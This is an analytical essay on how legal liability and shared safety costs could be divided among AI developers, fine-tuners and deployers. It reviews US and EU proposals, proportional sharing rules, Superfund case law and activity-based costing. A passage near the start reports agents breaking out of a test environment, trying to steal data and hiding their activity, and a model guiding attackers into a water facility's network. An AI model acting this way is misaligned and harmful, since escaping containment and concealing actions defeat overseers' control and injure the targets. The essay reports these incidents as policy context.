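*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes a bill from US senators that would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that the agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Both could be liable for the same attack. The two tests reflect what each party controls, since the operator decides what the agent does and the developer decides what it can do.

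Two incidents discussed at the hearing show how the bill would change the result. In the attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and tried to steal data and hide their activity. OpenAI was both developer and operator, so there would be no liability to divide between companies. The bill would remove the need to find a person who intended the attack, and the case would depend on whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable. A witness from the security company Dragos described a model that guided attackers into a water facility's control network and attempted more than 2,800 attacks on its login credentials. Those attackers already meant to break in, so the change would be that the model's developer could also be sued or prosecuted.

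The "should have known" test for developers is lenient for a civil claim but harsh for a criminal one, because it is a negligence standard and serious crimes usually require more than carelessness. Roll Call reports that, before the announcement, Hawley had described the plan as liability for "reckless" design. Recklessness would have been harder to prove. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. Developers might respond by withholding models from security researchers, who need the same skills as attackers. The sponsors could address much of this objection by keeping the negligence test for damages and requiring recklessness for criminal penalties.

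For open-weight models, liability would depend almost entirely on how courts interpret "reasonable". Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards, so a court could decide that no safeguard on such a model is reasonable if the model is good at hacking. That would come close to banning the release of the most capable open-weight models. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have written to policymakers opposing a ban on open models, arguing that these models strengthen defence and transparency. A court could instead require only that the safeguards were reasonable at the time of release, which would leave the operator as the main defendant.

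Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues on the subcommittee stressed a different risk, that the United States would fall behind China. A liability rule could in principle apply to Chinese developers that supply Americans, but an American victim would struggle to collect from a company with no assets in the United States. The rule might therefore burden American developers more than Chinese ones.

Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is simpler. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. There is a good argument for strict liability when third parties are harmed. If an agent attacks a company's server, that company has no contract with the developer or the operator, and it can't see the test results it would need to prove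 carelessness.

Users shape what an agent does, so if the developer always pays and no one can make the operator pay too, the operator has less reason to avoid giving the agent reckless instructions and too much access. A statute could solve this by giving the developer a contribution claim against an operator whose instructions helped cause the harm.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, reserves strict liability for catastrophes. It would treat both developing and releasing frontier models as ultra-hazardous activities. Including release would close the gap in that doctrine for models that a developer hands to others, which matters most for open weights. The institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, argues that no victim, deployer or downstream company could absorb or insure a loss on that scale.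 Developers may not be able to either. A company with $20bn in assets can't pay for $200bn of damage, so strict liability would have only part of its intended effect unless the developer also had to carry insurance or hold back the model.

### Protection in exchange for disclosure

Lummis's RISE Act, which covers AI products that doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use in their work, would move responsibility the other way. It would protect a developer from civil lawsuits if the developer published a model card, which summarises a model's testing and limits, and a model specification, which sets out how the model should behave. The developer would also have to tell professionals about known failures. According to NBC News, Lummis reasons that professionals can then understand the tools they choose and remain responsible for their own advice. The protection would not cover recklessness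 or wilful misconduct.

Ramakrishnan concedes that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from sharing what they know about dangers. The best argument for the RISE Act is that it would address this weakness by protecting developers who share that knowledge.

However, a protected developer would have less reason to fix the failures it disclosed. It would also gain little from further testing, because it would have less to disclose if it found fewer problems. The exception for recklessness would apply to a developer that ignored an obvious danger, but not to one that ran mediocre tests and published the results honestly.

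The effect on the patient depends on state law. Suppose both the developer and the fine-tuner qualified for protection in the $10m case. Under several liability, the patient could collect only the hospital's $2m share. Under joint and several liability, the hospital would owe the whole $10m and probably could not seek contribution from the protected companies. If the clinician had read the note carefully and still could not have noticed the error, the hospital might owe nothing and the patient would bear the entire loss.

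The bill could also put the cost of prevention on the wrong party. In the earlier example, preventing wrong doses would cost the fine-tuner $0.5m a year and the hospital $0.8m. Because the bill would protect the fine-tuner, the hospital would have to either pay for its own, more expensive method or negotiate for the fine-tuner's cheaper one. The protection makes more sense for legal research or complex diagnosis, where the professional can judge the answer better than the company that built the tool.

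### The withdrawn European directive

The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have been a modest law. It would have kept each country's rules on fault and used two main measures to make them easier to use against companies that develop or deploy AI.

The simpler measure would have let a court order a provider or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence to someone with a plausible claim. If the company refused, the court would have presumed a breach of the relevant duty of care unless the company proved otherwise.

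The other device was a presumption about causation. Suppose the fine-tuner had failed to test the scribe's accuracy as the AI Act required, and the scribe then wrote the wrong dose. The patient would have had to prove the failure, show that it had probably influenced the output, and prove that the output caused the injury. The court would then have presumed that the failure caused the output, a link hidden inside the software. The presumption could have applied to a provider that broke the AI Act's design and testing rules, or to a deployer that ignored the instructions or fed the system irrelevant data. For systems that were not high-risk, it would have applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove.

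The proposal covered any kind of damage that national law compensated, and both businesses and individuals could have claimed under it. It would therefore have covered discrimination and purely financial losses, which the Product Liability Directive does not. Its weakness was that victims would still have had to show fault.

According to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission withdrew the proposal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. The argument reopened after the summer's incidents with AI agents, and on 22 October 2026 it split the centrist parties in the European Parliament that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone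 would expect the manufacturer to pay. She asked for a liability act that also covers testing and development.

Arba Kokalari, the Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on this year's amendments to the AI Act, replied that the Act already gives Europe a full rulebook and that Europe needs less regulation. Jahangir notes that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has likewise said the Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. The division isn't entirely along party lines, since Axel Voss, a German centre-right member, has also spoken publicly about gaps in the law.

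Kokalari's reply doesn't fully answer the complaint, because the AI Act gives victims no damages. Van Sparrentak's comparison overlooks the Product Liability Directive, which from 9 December treats software much like a phone charger, at least in countries that have passed it into law. The liability gap is narrower than either side suggests and consists mainly of discrimination, financial harm, losses to businesses, and accidents before a product reaches the market.

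Reviving the 2022 text would help more with losses and discrimination than with accidents during testing. Its disclosure rule applied to high-risk systems, which would not normally include an unreleased general-purpose model, so a law aimed at testing would need its own rule. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. That approach depends on what a model can do rather than whether it has been sold.

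### Final shares and the role of contracts

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023), which proposes joint liability for risks that a developer and a deployer both shape, comes closer to a general scheme than any of the bills. It assigns liability to the developer or the deployer according to whether the source of harm is inside or outside the AI system. The developer would be liable if the model confused two drug names, and the hospital would be liable if it used the scribe for an unsuitable task. The scheme works less well for emergent misalignment, which arises from both companies' work. Joint liability would protect the patient in that case, but the paper gives no formula for how much each company should finally pay.

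The AI LEAD Act has the same omission. It limits a deployer's indemnity to the part of the damages attributable to the developer's conduct but gives no method for calculating that part, and it has no rule for two developers. A company that paid the patient might not have a contribution claim. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), the US Supreme Court refused to let companies liable under federal antitrust law seek contribution from each other, because Congress had not provided for it. If courts treated the AI LEAD Act the same way, the model's developer could pay for the whole injury and recover nothing from a solvent fine-tuner that was more at fault.

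Companies that deal with each other directly could reasonably set their shares by contract instead. They know their own costs better than a legislature does, and they can pay each other to take on duties. If a statute made the hospital liable for wrong doses, the hospital could pay the fine-tuner $0.6m a year to check them. The hospital would spend $0.2m less than on a second reading, and the fine-tuner would earn $0.1m more than the checks cost.

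The Future of Life Institute (2026) objects that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can do little to test or fix the underlying model. A start-up that needs a particular model may have to accept such terms, which leaves the developer with less reason to fix the model. A contract between the companies also cannot bind the patient, who did not sign it.

A statute can fix what the victim may collect and let the companies negotiate who finally pays. The AI LEAD Act only partly does this. It would ban contract terms between a developer and a deployer that unreasonably limit liability under the Act. It is unclear whether the ban covers a clause in which a deployer, such as a hospital, promises to reimburse the developer, since the developer would still be fully liable to the patient. For individually negotiated contracts, the ban mentions only deployers, so a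 fine-tuner, which the bill counts as a developer, might have less protection from its supplier than the hospital has.

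## Proportional rules

None of the bills gives a formula for the companies' final shares, so a court or a contract has to supply one. The usual choice is a proportional rule, under which each party pays in proportion to one measured quantity, such as revenue or percentage of fault. That quantity is called the base. If the total is C and party i has bᵢ of the base, then

party i pays C × bᵢ ÷ (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ).

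The formula can divide both damages and safety costs. In the $10m injury case, it divided damages using percentage of fault as the base. The arithmetic is easy once the parties agree on a base, but different bases give very different results.

### Choosing the base

The table below splits the cost of the $9m joint safety programme on five different bases. The compute row uses the earlier example of fine-tuning on medical text, which took 1/150,000 of the original model's training compute. Usage is the number of notes each company helps to produce.

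| Base | Developer pays ($m) | Fine-tuner pays ($m) | Hospital pays ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (90, 6 and 4 per cent) | 8.10 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Training compute | 9.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Usage | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Percentage of fault (30, 50 and 20) | 2.70 | 4.50 | 1.80 |
| Stand-alone cost (6, 4 and 3) | 4.15 | 2.77 | 2.08 |
| *Range each could accept* | *4 to 6* | *1 to 4* | *1 to 3* |

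If the bill were divided in proportion to revenue, the developer would pay $2.10m more than it would cost to do its own safety work alone. The other two would each pay less than the $1m that their participation adds to the bill. The developer would therefore join only if a regulator forced it to. A regulator might do so on the ground that whoever profits most should pay most, which is the benefit principle in Teichmann's list. But revenue is only loosely related to the amount of safety work. If the developer raised its licence fee, its share of the bill would rise too, even though no one had more testing to do.

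A split based on training compute would be even more lopsided. The fine-tuner would pay about $60, and the hospital, which trains nothing, would pay nothing. Like the EU's compute test, this measure does not account for how a small amount of fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training.

Usage is a poor basis for dividing costs within one chain because every note passes through all three companies, so they pay equal shares regardless of what each one does. It makes more sense between companies in the same position. If ten hospitals shared an incident-reporting system, charging each by its number of notes would be reasonable. Activity-based allocation often uses such counts as cost drivers.

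Fault is a natural basis for dividing damages, but it is awkward to apply to prevention because nobody is at fault for an injury that hasn't happened. The companies could use findings of fault from past cases, but a new product has no past cases. The table omits market share because that measure compares companies that sell the same product, and these three companies sell different products.

Stand-alone cost is the only base in the table that keeps all three companies within their acceptable ranges. Each pays 31 per cent less than it would alone. No pair would save money by leaving, either. The fine-tuner and the hospital come closest, since together they pay $4.85m for work that would cost them $5m as a pair.

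That result depends on the numbers. Suppose instead that the developer needed $6m of work that was no use to the others, while the fine-tuner and the hospital both needed the same $3m of work. The total would still be $9m, but with stand-alone costs of $6m, $3m and $3m, the developer would pay $4.5m and the others $2.25m each. The fine-tuner and the hospital would together pay $4.5m for $3m of work, subsidising the developer by $1.5m. The rule doesn't account for which companies' needs overlap, which is the main reason to consider the Shapley value instead. Each company would also have a reason to understate its stand-alone cost, which nobody else can observe.

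### Merging and splitting

The mathematical case for proportional rules is that companies can't lower their joint bill by reorganizing on paper. Equal shares don't prevent this. If the three companies split the $9m equally, the developer and the fine-tuner pay $6m between them, but if those two merge, they count as one of two companies and pay $4.5m.

Rules that look fairer can have the same weakness. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai give the example of a bankrupt firm with $6 left that owes three creditors $1, $3 and $3. One well-known rule divides the money as equally as possible without giving anyone more than they are owed, so the creditors receive $1, $2.50 and $2.50. If the second creditor first transfers $1 of its claim to the first, the claims become $2, $2 and $3, and everyone receives $2. The first two creditors then have $4 between them instead of $3.50. Under the proportional rule, they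 would together receive 4/7 of the money with or without the transfer.

The proportional rule is essentially the only one that prevents this. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, prove it for three or more parties. In terms of costs, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If two companies can't change their joint bill by moving some of the base between them, that bill depends only on their combined base.
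2. If a company with none of the base pays nothing, then a company that takes over another's whole base must pay what the two paid before.
3. The charge for a base of x + y therefore equals the charge for x plus the charge for y.
4. If no charge can be negative, the only formula with this property is a fixed price per unit of the base.
5. The charges must add up to C, so the price is C divided by the total base.

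The first condition has no effect when only two companies are involved, because together they always pay all of C, however they arrange the base.

Economists reached this result in stages. O'Neill's *A problem of rights arbitration from the Talmud* (1982) introduced the requirement that nobody should gain by merging or splitting claims, and showed that only the proportional rule satisfies this and four other conditions. According to Ju and colleagues, Chun's *The proportional solution for rights problems* (1988) showed that one of those conditions was unnecessary, and de Frutos (1999) replaced two more with the requirement that no award be negative. Ju and colleagues then showed that it is enough to rule out gains by pairs. Moulin's *Equal or proportional division of a surplus, and other methods* (1987) studied joint-venture profits and used four conditions, including one against gainful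 transfers, to characterise both equal and proportional sharing. Equal sharing meets Moulin's transfer condition because moving costs between partners doesn't change the number of partners, but it fails O'Neill's requirement because merging does change that number.

Resistance to restructuring is useful in AI because companies merge and divide. SpaceX bought Cursor in 2026, and Williams and colleagues warn that a parent company could set up a subsidiary to avoid rules on training. But the proof applies only if the base is additive, meaning that a merged company's base is the sum of the original companies' bases. Ju and colleagues build this into their definition of a merger. Training compute and sales to outside customers are additive, but several of the other bases aren't.

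Stand-alone cost fails because merged companies no longer duplicate work. The developer and the fine-tuner have stand-alone costs of $6m and $4m, but as one company their stand-alone cost would be $8m. Their joint share would fall from $6.92m to $9m × 8/11, or $6.55m, and the hospital's would rise from $2.08m to $2.45m. The $0.38m saving is too small to justify a merger, but the two companies might well register for the programme as a single participant, so its rules would have to define who counts as one.

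Dividing costs by usage fails within a chain because a developer and fine-tuner could pay less by merging. The merged company would help to produce the same number of notes as each did separately, so it would pay $4.5m instead of their combined $6m, as it would under equal shares.

Revenue can also fail as a basis for dividing costs, depending on how the companies count it. Suppose the hospital earns $10m from using the scribe and pays $9.6m of it to the fine-tuner, which pays $9m to the developer. They keep $0.4m, $0.6m and $9m respectively, which are the 4, 6 and 90 per cent in the example. If the rule used gross revenue instead, the hospital would count $10m, the fine-tuner $9.6m and the developer $9m, and the developer and fine-tuner would together pay $5.85m of the $9m being divided. If those two merged, the licence fee between them would no longer count as revenue. The merged company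 would count $9.6m against the hospital's $10m, and would pay only $4.41m. A contract that uses revenue should therefore subtract what each participant pays to the others.

A rule can also combine additive bases and still resist restructuring, as long as the weights don't depend on how the companies divide each base among themselves. Suppose the companies split half of the $9m by revenue after payments to each other and half by fault percentages from past cases, and a merged company kept the combined percentages of its parts. The developer would pay $5.40m, the fine-tuner $2.52m and the hospital $1.08m. These amounts happen to fall within the acceptable ranges, although neither base alone produces amounts that do.

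None of this shows which base is right. Training compute and revenue after payments are both safe against mergers, yet the fine-tuner pays $60 under the first and $540,000 under the second. The proof also covers only transfers within a group, not a company that shrinks its base. For example, a developer that gave its model away to attract customers to its cloud service could report no revenue from the scribe and pay nothing.

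### Fault and market share in court

Courts use the proportional rule whenever they apply comparative fault. A jury assigns each party a percentage of the blame, totaling 100, and these percentages determine each party's final share of the damages. A court that divides a bankrupt company's share among the solvent ones applies the same rule, using only the solvent companies' percentages.

When a proportional rule has a threshold, liability can depend on how a developer divides its work among companies. In Texas, a developer that was 60 per cent responsible could be jointly liable for the whole loss, whereas two sister companies that were each 30 per cent responsible would owe only their own shares. A developer with separate companies for training and distribution might therefore be better protected than one that did both itself.

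The percentages are judgements about conduct, so companies can't know them when they set their safety budgets. Two juries could reasonably choose different percentages for the same scribe. That uncertainty may be acceptable after an injury, when the alternative is to leave the loss undivided, but it would make the percentages a poor basis for an annual bill.

The Supreme Court of California adopted market share as a basis for dividing liability in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Doctors had prescribed the drug DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, and some of their daughters developed cancer years later. About 200 companies had made DES to an identical formula, and pharmacists often supplied whichever brand they had in stock. Judith Sindell could not find out which company had made the DES her mother took. The court held that if she sued the makers of a substantial share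 of the drug, each would be liable for a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the doses her mother took. One company had already left the case by showing that it started making DES only after Sindell was born.

A proportional rule can roughly match what a company pays to the harm it caused across many cases, even though it doesn't do so in each case. Suppose DES injured 1,000 women, each with a loss of $1m, and one company made 10 per cent of the drug. The company would pay $100,000 to each woman, or $100m in all. Its own doses would have injured about 100 of them, causing $100m of harm, so the total would be roughly right, although other companies' products would have injured most of the women it paid.

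Justice Richardson, dissenting, objected that a company could have to pay even when it was much more likely than not to have played no part in the injury. He also expected the companies that could be sued in California to end up paying for those that couldn't. That happens if the court calculates each company's share from the defendants' combined sales, but not if it uses the whole market. If the makers in court had 80 per cent of the market, a woman with a $1m loss would receive the full $1m under the first method and $800,000 under the second. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the Supreme Court of California chose the whole market, so the injured person bears the missing share.

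A patient harmed by an AI scribe's error could face Sindell's problem if the scribe sent each request to whichever of several models was cheapest and kept no record of which one it used. But the DES makers sold the same drug, while AI models differ greatly in how dangerous they are. In the benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.306 and Gemma-4-31B scored 0.079. If the two had equal sales, a court could multiply sales by these scores and assign about 79% of the damages to Llama's maker and 21% to Gemma's, instead of dividing them equally. These weights would be rough because the scores measure only one kind of weakness. Open-weight models also lack a sales figure, and download counts don't measure how much anyone used them. Requiring the scribe's maker to keep logs would cost less than estimating these shares afterwards.

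### The arithmetic of Burlington Northern

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. United States* (2009) shows how a court can run into difficulty by combining several bases for dividing liability. It arose under Superfund, the common name for the 1980 American law that makes companies pay to clean up contaminated land. The site was in Arvin, California, where a farm chemicals business called Brown & Bryant had operated from 1960 to 1989. Two railway companies had leased the business a small part of the land. By the time of the trial, Brown & Bryant was insolvent, and the federal and state governments had spent more than $8m on the clean-up.

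The trial court calculated the railways' share from three figures:

- their parcel was 19 per cent of the site's area;
- the business had leased it for 13 years, or 45 per cent of its time in operation;
- only two of the three main chemicals had caused significant contamination from that parcel, and those two accounted for about two-thirds of the pollution that needed cleaning up.

The lower court multiplied 0.19 × 0.45 × 0.66 to get 0.056, rounded up to 6 per cent, and then added half again for possible errors, making 9 per cent. The Supreme Court accepted the result. It found the evidence for the two-thirds figure weaker but thought the mistake harmless, because multiplying by two-thirds and then by 1.5 cancels out, and area and time alone also give about 9 per cent.

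Mugdan (2010), in *The Burlington Court's Flawed Arithmetic*, objects that shares calculated this way don't add up to 100 per cent. Brown & Bryant owned 81 per cent of the land and used it for the whole period with all the chemicals, so its share would be 81 per cent. Adding the other 6 per cent gives only 87. In another of Mugdan's examples, two equally polluting companies run a site one after the other for ten years each, using different chemicals. Each has 100 per cent of the area, 50 per cent of the time and 50 per cent of the chemicals, so each owes 25 per cent and half the bill is assigned to no one. A single company that ran the site for all twenty years would owe the whole bill, and could have halved it by splitting into two successive owners.

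For a court determined to use these factors, Mugdan proposes scaling the products up until they total 100 per cent. The railways' share becomes 6.9 per cent and Brown & Bryant's 93.1 per cent. This is the proportional rule with the product of the three fractions as its base. Scaling corrects the total, but the base still isn't additive. In the example of the two successive companies, it also still counts one difference twice, because each chemical belongs to one period.

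A physical quantity would be a better base. The railways' 0.9 acres were in use for 13 years, or 11.7 acre-years, and Brown & Bryant's 3.8 acres for about 29 years, or 110.2 acre-years, so the railways' share is 9.6 per cent. The trial court also found that activities releasing chemicals were at least ten times greater on Brown & Bryant's land, which would put the railways' share at no more than 1/11, or 9.1 per cent. The final figure of 9 per cent was therefore sensible, despite the poor method used to reach it.

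An AI developer might similarly argue that it supplied 60 per cent of the relevant code, for 50 per cent of the product's life, and influenced 40 per cent of its failure types, then multiply these figures to get a share of 12 per cent. Every further factor would shrink that share, so a court should calculate every party's share in the same way and check that they add up to 100 per cent.

### Superfund as a model for AI

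Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, proposes that each company's share of liability should depend on how far its intentional decisions shaped the harmful output. Hilbert traces these decisions through five layers, from the choice of what a model is trained to achieve to the duty to watch for harm after deployment. When different companies supply data, train, fine-tune and deploy a model, Hilbert suggests using Superfund as a template, describing it as a law under which each party is liable for its share and has the burden of showing otherwise.

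That description reverses the default, which under Superfund is that a party is liable for the entire clean-up unless it proves a reasonable basis for dividing the harm. The railways paid 9 per cent because the courts found such a basis, even though the railways had done little to help them find it. Parties had rarely succeeded with this defence before the ruling, according to Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Considers CERCLA Liability in Burlington Northern*. Mugdan expected the defence to remain available at only a small minority of sites.

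The difference matters most when someone can't pay. In the $10m case with a bankrupt fine-tuner, Hilbert's version would work like several liability and leave the patient $5m short. Under the actual Superfund rule, the developer could avoid joint and several liability only by proving that its 30 per cent was a separable part of the harm. In Burlington Northern, the railways were liable only for their own share, about $0.7m of the governments' first $8m in costs. Goodwin's *Supreme Court Endorses Apportionment of Liability and Clarifies Arranger Liability* (2009) notes that the governments had no one to pursue for a large remaining share.

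AI companies would often struggle to prove that a harm is divisible. Chemical spills largely add up, so a court can ask how much came from each parcel, but emergent misalignment causes harm only when both contributions are present. Hilbert accepts that joint and several liability applies where contributions can't be separated, and warns against treating the layers as independent events and multiplying their probabilities. If many AI harms are like this, a faithful copy of Superfund would mostly produce joint and several liability, with the shares settled afterwards in contribution claims. Courts may consider whatever fairness factors they think appropriate in those claims, but not when deciding whether harm is divisible. This would protect patients well but would not supply a formula for setting the shares.

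Burlington Northern is also a discouraging precedent for anyone who wants to hold upstream companies liable. Shell had sold Brown & Bryant two of the three main chemicals and knew that deliveries of one of them, a pesticide called D-D, regularly caused spills. The trial court gave Shell a 6 per cent share of the liability, but the Supreme Court found it not liable because it had not intended the spills and had encouraged its distributors to prevent them. Justice Ginsburg dissented, noting that Shell had controlled how D-D was delivered. A developer that knew its customers' fine-tuning often weakened safeguards, and published a guide to avoiding this, would be in much the same position as Shell. Hilbert would hold such a developer responsible for design decisions that made the harm foreseeable. To achieve that, an AI statute based on Superfund would need a broader definition of who is liable.

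Hilbert's rule would also need a measurable base. Acres and years have units, but how much an intention shaped an output doesn't, so in practice a jury would set the percentages. Hilbert also mentions a possible precedent that has a unit, the American excise tax on each vaccine dose, which pays into a compensation fund. A similar charge on each use of an AI model would be a proportional rule with usage as its base. It would be easy to calculate for models that developers run themselves, but at a flat rate a careful developer would pay as much per use as a careless one.

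## Activity-based allocation and accounting practice

Under activity-based allocation, the parties trace safety costs to activities, such as testing or monitoring, and each pays according to how much of each activity it causes. A flat charge on each use of a model instead allocates the cost of every kind of safety work by usage alone. ("Activity level" has a different meaning in the economics of accident law.) Activity-based allocation suits some costs better than others, so accountants first sort costs by how they arise.

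### Direct, common and joint costs

A direct cost belongs to one party alone, like the hospital's $1m for teaching clinicians to review notes.

A common cost is the cost of a service that several parties use. In a chapter of *Cost Allocation* (Young, 1985), Gary Biddle and Richard Steinberg give the example of a computer department that serves several divisions of a firm. The programme's incident-reporting system is similar. The companies can count the reports each one files, but that count doesn't determine what each should pay.

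A joint cost arises when one process yields several products and no part of the cost can be traced to any one of them. Biddle and Steinberg's example is a steer, which provides both beef and hide. If a packing house pays $1,000 for the steer, it could assign $900 to the beef and $100 to the hide, or $600 and $400, without changing the total. Market prices show what the beef and hide are worth, but not how much of the $1,000 was spent on each.

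AI training has joint costs too. Suppose a developer spends $3m on a round of training that makes its model both better at medicine and less likely to invent a dose. No invoice or computer log could show how much of the $3m paid for safety.

Many economists have advised firms to leave such costs undivided. George Stigler, whom Biddle and Steinberg quote, called it irrational to let an allocated common cost change how much a firm produces. For example, if a formula charged the hospital $3.2m, the hospital would leave the programme and do its own work for $3m, raising the three companies' total spending from $9m to $11m.

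### How activity-based costing works

Robin Cooper and Robert Kaplan, who did much to popularise activity-based costing in the 1980s, were trying to correct accounts that spread overheads across products by volume. The method has four steps:

1. List the activities that cost money.
2. Put the cost of each activity, including staff, computing and equipment, into its own pool.
3. Choose a cost driver for each pool, meaning a measured quantity such as the number of test runs.
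4. Divide each pool by the total quantity of its driver to get a rate, and charge each party that rate for the quantity it used.

*Getting Your ABCs Right* gives the example of a factory that spends $1,000 on tooling and makes 200 units of product A and 50 of product B. Spreading the cost by volume gives $4 a unit, or $800 for A and $200 for B. But each product used $500 of tooling, which is $2.50 a unit for A and $10 for B. A manager who relied on the volume-based figures would underestimate the cost of B by $6 a unit.

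According to *Annotated Bibliography*'s summary of their 1988 article, Cooper and Kaplan would charge the cost of nearly all of a company's activities to its products, except for excess capacity and research on new products. Meister (2003), summarising a later article of theirs, describes the method as a way to estimate the cost of the resources a company uses to produce its outputs. That description would leave out the cost of idle machines, which is consistent with the exception for excess capacity.

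Suppose a $4m testing facility can handle 1,250 runs a year but its users need only 1,000. At $3,200 a run, users would pay $3.2m, and whoever decided the facility's size would pay the remaining $0.8m. At $4,000 a run, users would also pay for the idle capacity, and the rate would rise whenever one of them used fewer runs. The exception for research matters in AI because it would keep the cost of a developer's work on safety methods for future models out of the bill for today's scribe.

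### The $9m programme with four cost drivers

The table below regroups the programme's $9m into four activities and assumes no idle capacity. The activities and drivers are invented. Ratios are in the order developer, fine-tuner, hospital.

| Activity | Cost ($m) | Cost driver | Ratio | Developer ($m) | Fine-tuner ($m) | Hospital ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 4 | Test runs | 70:20:10 | 2.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
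| Retesting after changes | 2 | Changes made | 1:3:0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| Monitoring | 2 | Logged requests | 50:0:50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Incident response | 1 | Incidents traced to the company | 1:1:2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| **Total** | **9** | | | **4.55** | **2.55** | **1.90** |

Each company pays an amount it could accept, and no pair would save money by leaving. The fine-tuner and the hospital come closest to doing so, as they pay $4.45m together for work that would cost them $5m as a pair. Companies also can't reduce their joint bill by merging on paper, because each cost pool is divided in proportion to driver counts. This holds as long as a merged company's driver counts equal the sum of its members' counts.

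The allocation fits the stand-alone costs partly by luck, since the drivers take no account of those costs. If most of the monitoring budget paid people to review requests that software had flagged, flagged requests would be a reasonable driver, perhaps a better one than logged requests. If 10 per cent of flagged requests came from the developer and 90 per cent from the hospital, the developer's total would fall to $3.75m, less than the $4m it adds to the bill. The fine-tuner and the hospital would together pay $5.25m, more than they would pay without the developer.

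The choice of driver for testing also matters. The developer's tests may be much larger than the others', so the companies might divide testing costs by the computing power used, in the ratio 95:4:1, instead of by the number of runs.

| Testing driver | Monitoring driver | Developer ($m) | Fine-tuner ($m) | Hospital ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | Logged requests | 4.55 | 2.55 | 1.90 |
| Runs | Flagged requests | 3.75 | 2.55 | 2.70 |
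| Compute | Logged requests | 5.55 | 1.91 | 1.54 |
| Compute | Flagged requests | 4.75 | 1.91 | 2.34 |

The accounting scholar Arthur Thomas called this kind of spread the range of ambiguity, meaning how far one party's amount can vary with the choice of method when there is no conclusive reason to prefer any of them. Here the range is $1.80m for the developer, $1.16m for the hospital and $0.64m for the fine-tuner. These ranges are much narrower than under the five single bases, where the developer's share ran from $2.70m to $9m, but adding a few other plausible drivers would widen them again. Companies that use this method would do well to agree on the drivers before counting anything, since each will otherwise argue for whichever driver lowers its own bill.

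### Separable costs, remaining benefits

American water agencies faced a similar problem with dams. One dam can serve navigation, flood control and electricity generation, and most of its concrete serves all three. The Tennessee Valley Authority Act of 1933 required the Authority, a federal agency, to divide the cost of its dams among these purposes. The Authority said it had relied on judgement rather than a formula. According to Young, the economist J. S. Ransmeier found that it had used a formula and rounded the results. Ransmeier also compared relying on judgement alone to a "trance method" of valuation.

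The formula developed into the separable costs, remaining benefits method. A purpose's separable cost is its incremental cost. Its remaining benefit is its stand-alone cost minus its separable cost. Each purpose pays its separable cost plus a share of whatever is left, in proportion to its remaining benefit:

charge = separable cost + (total cost − all separable costs) × remaining benefit ÷ all remaining benefits.

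For the safety programme, the calculation goes as follows, with the last two rows rounded.

| | Developer ($m) | Fine-tuner ($m) | Hospital ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone cost | 6 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Separable cost | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Remaining benefit | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Share of the other $3m | 0.86 | 1.29 | 0.86 | 3 |
| Charge | 4.86 | 2.29 | 1.86 | 9 |

The Authority's own costs, which Young reproduces, show the method on a larger scale. Serving the three purposes together cost $412.6m, compared with $554.4m for separate projects. The formula allocates $117.5m to navigation, $99.2m to flood control and $196.0m to power.

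A purpose's benefit can also be less than its stand-alone cost. According to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *EP 1165-2-1*, each purpose must carry at least its separable cost and no more than its benefits. Agencies therefore calculate the remaining benefit from the lower of the benefit and the stand-alone cost. If the programme were worth only $2m to the hospital, the hospital's remaining benefit would fall to $1m and its charge to $1.50m. This gives the hospital a reason to understate what the programme is worth to it, and Young warns that benefit estimates are often conjectural and open to manipulation.

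Loughlin (1977), in *The efficiency and equity of cost allocation methods for multipurpose water projects*, compared this method with two others that agencies used and found that only this method met all three of the paper's efficiency criteria. In an earlier example, charging by stand-alone cost gave the developer a $1.5m subsidy. This method removes that subsidy because the developer pays for its own $6m of work and the other two split the $3m that only they need.

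With more than three parties, the formula can go wrong because it leaves out what smaller groups could do on their own. Suppose two developers share a $6m test and three hospitals share a $6m reporting system. Removing any one company would not reduce the total cost, so no company has a separable cost and each has a remaining benefit of $6m. The formula therefore splits the $12m equally, and each company pays $2.4m. The three hospitals together pay $7.2m for a system that costs $6m, so they would do better to leave.

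### Thomas's case against allocation

In studies published in 1969 and 1974, Thomas argued that accountants should stop making most of these allocations. In the later study, he called them "incorrigible", meaning that no fact about the world could show them to be right or wrong.

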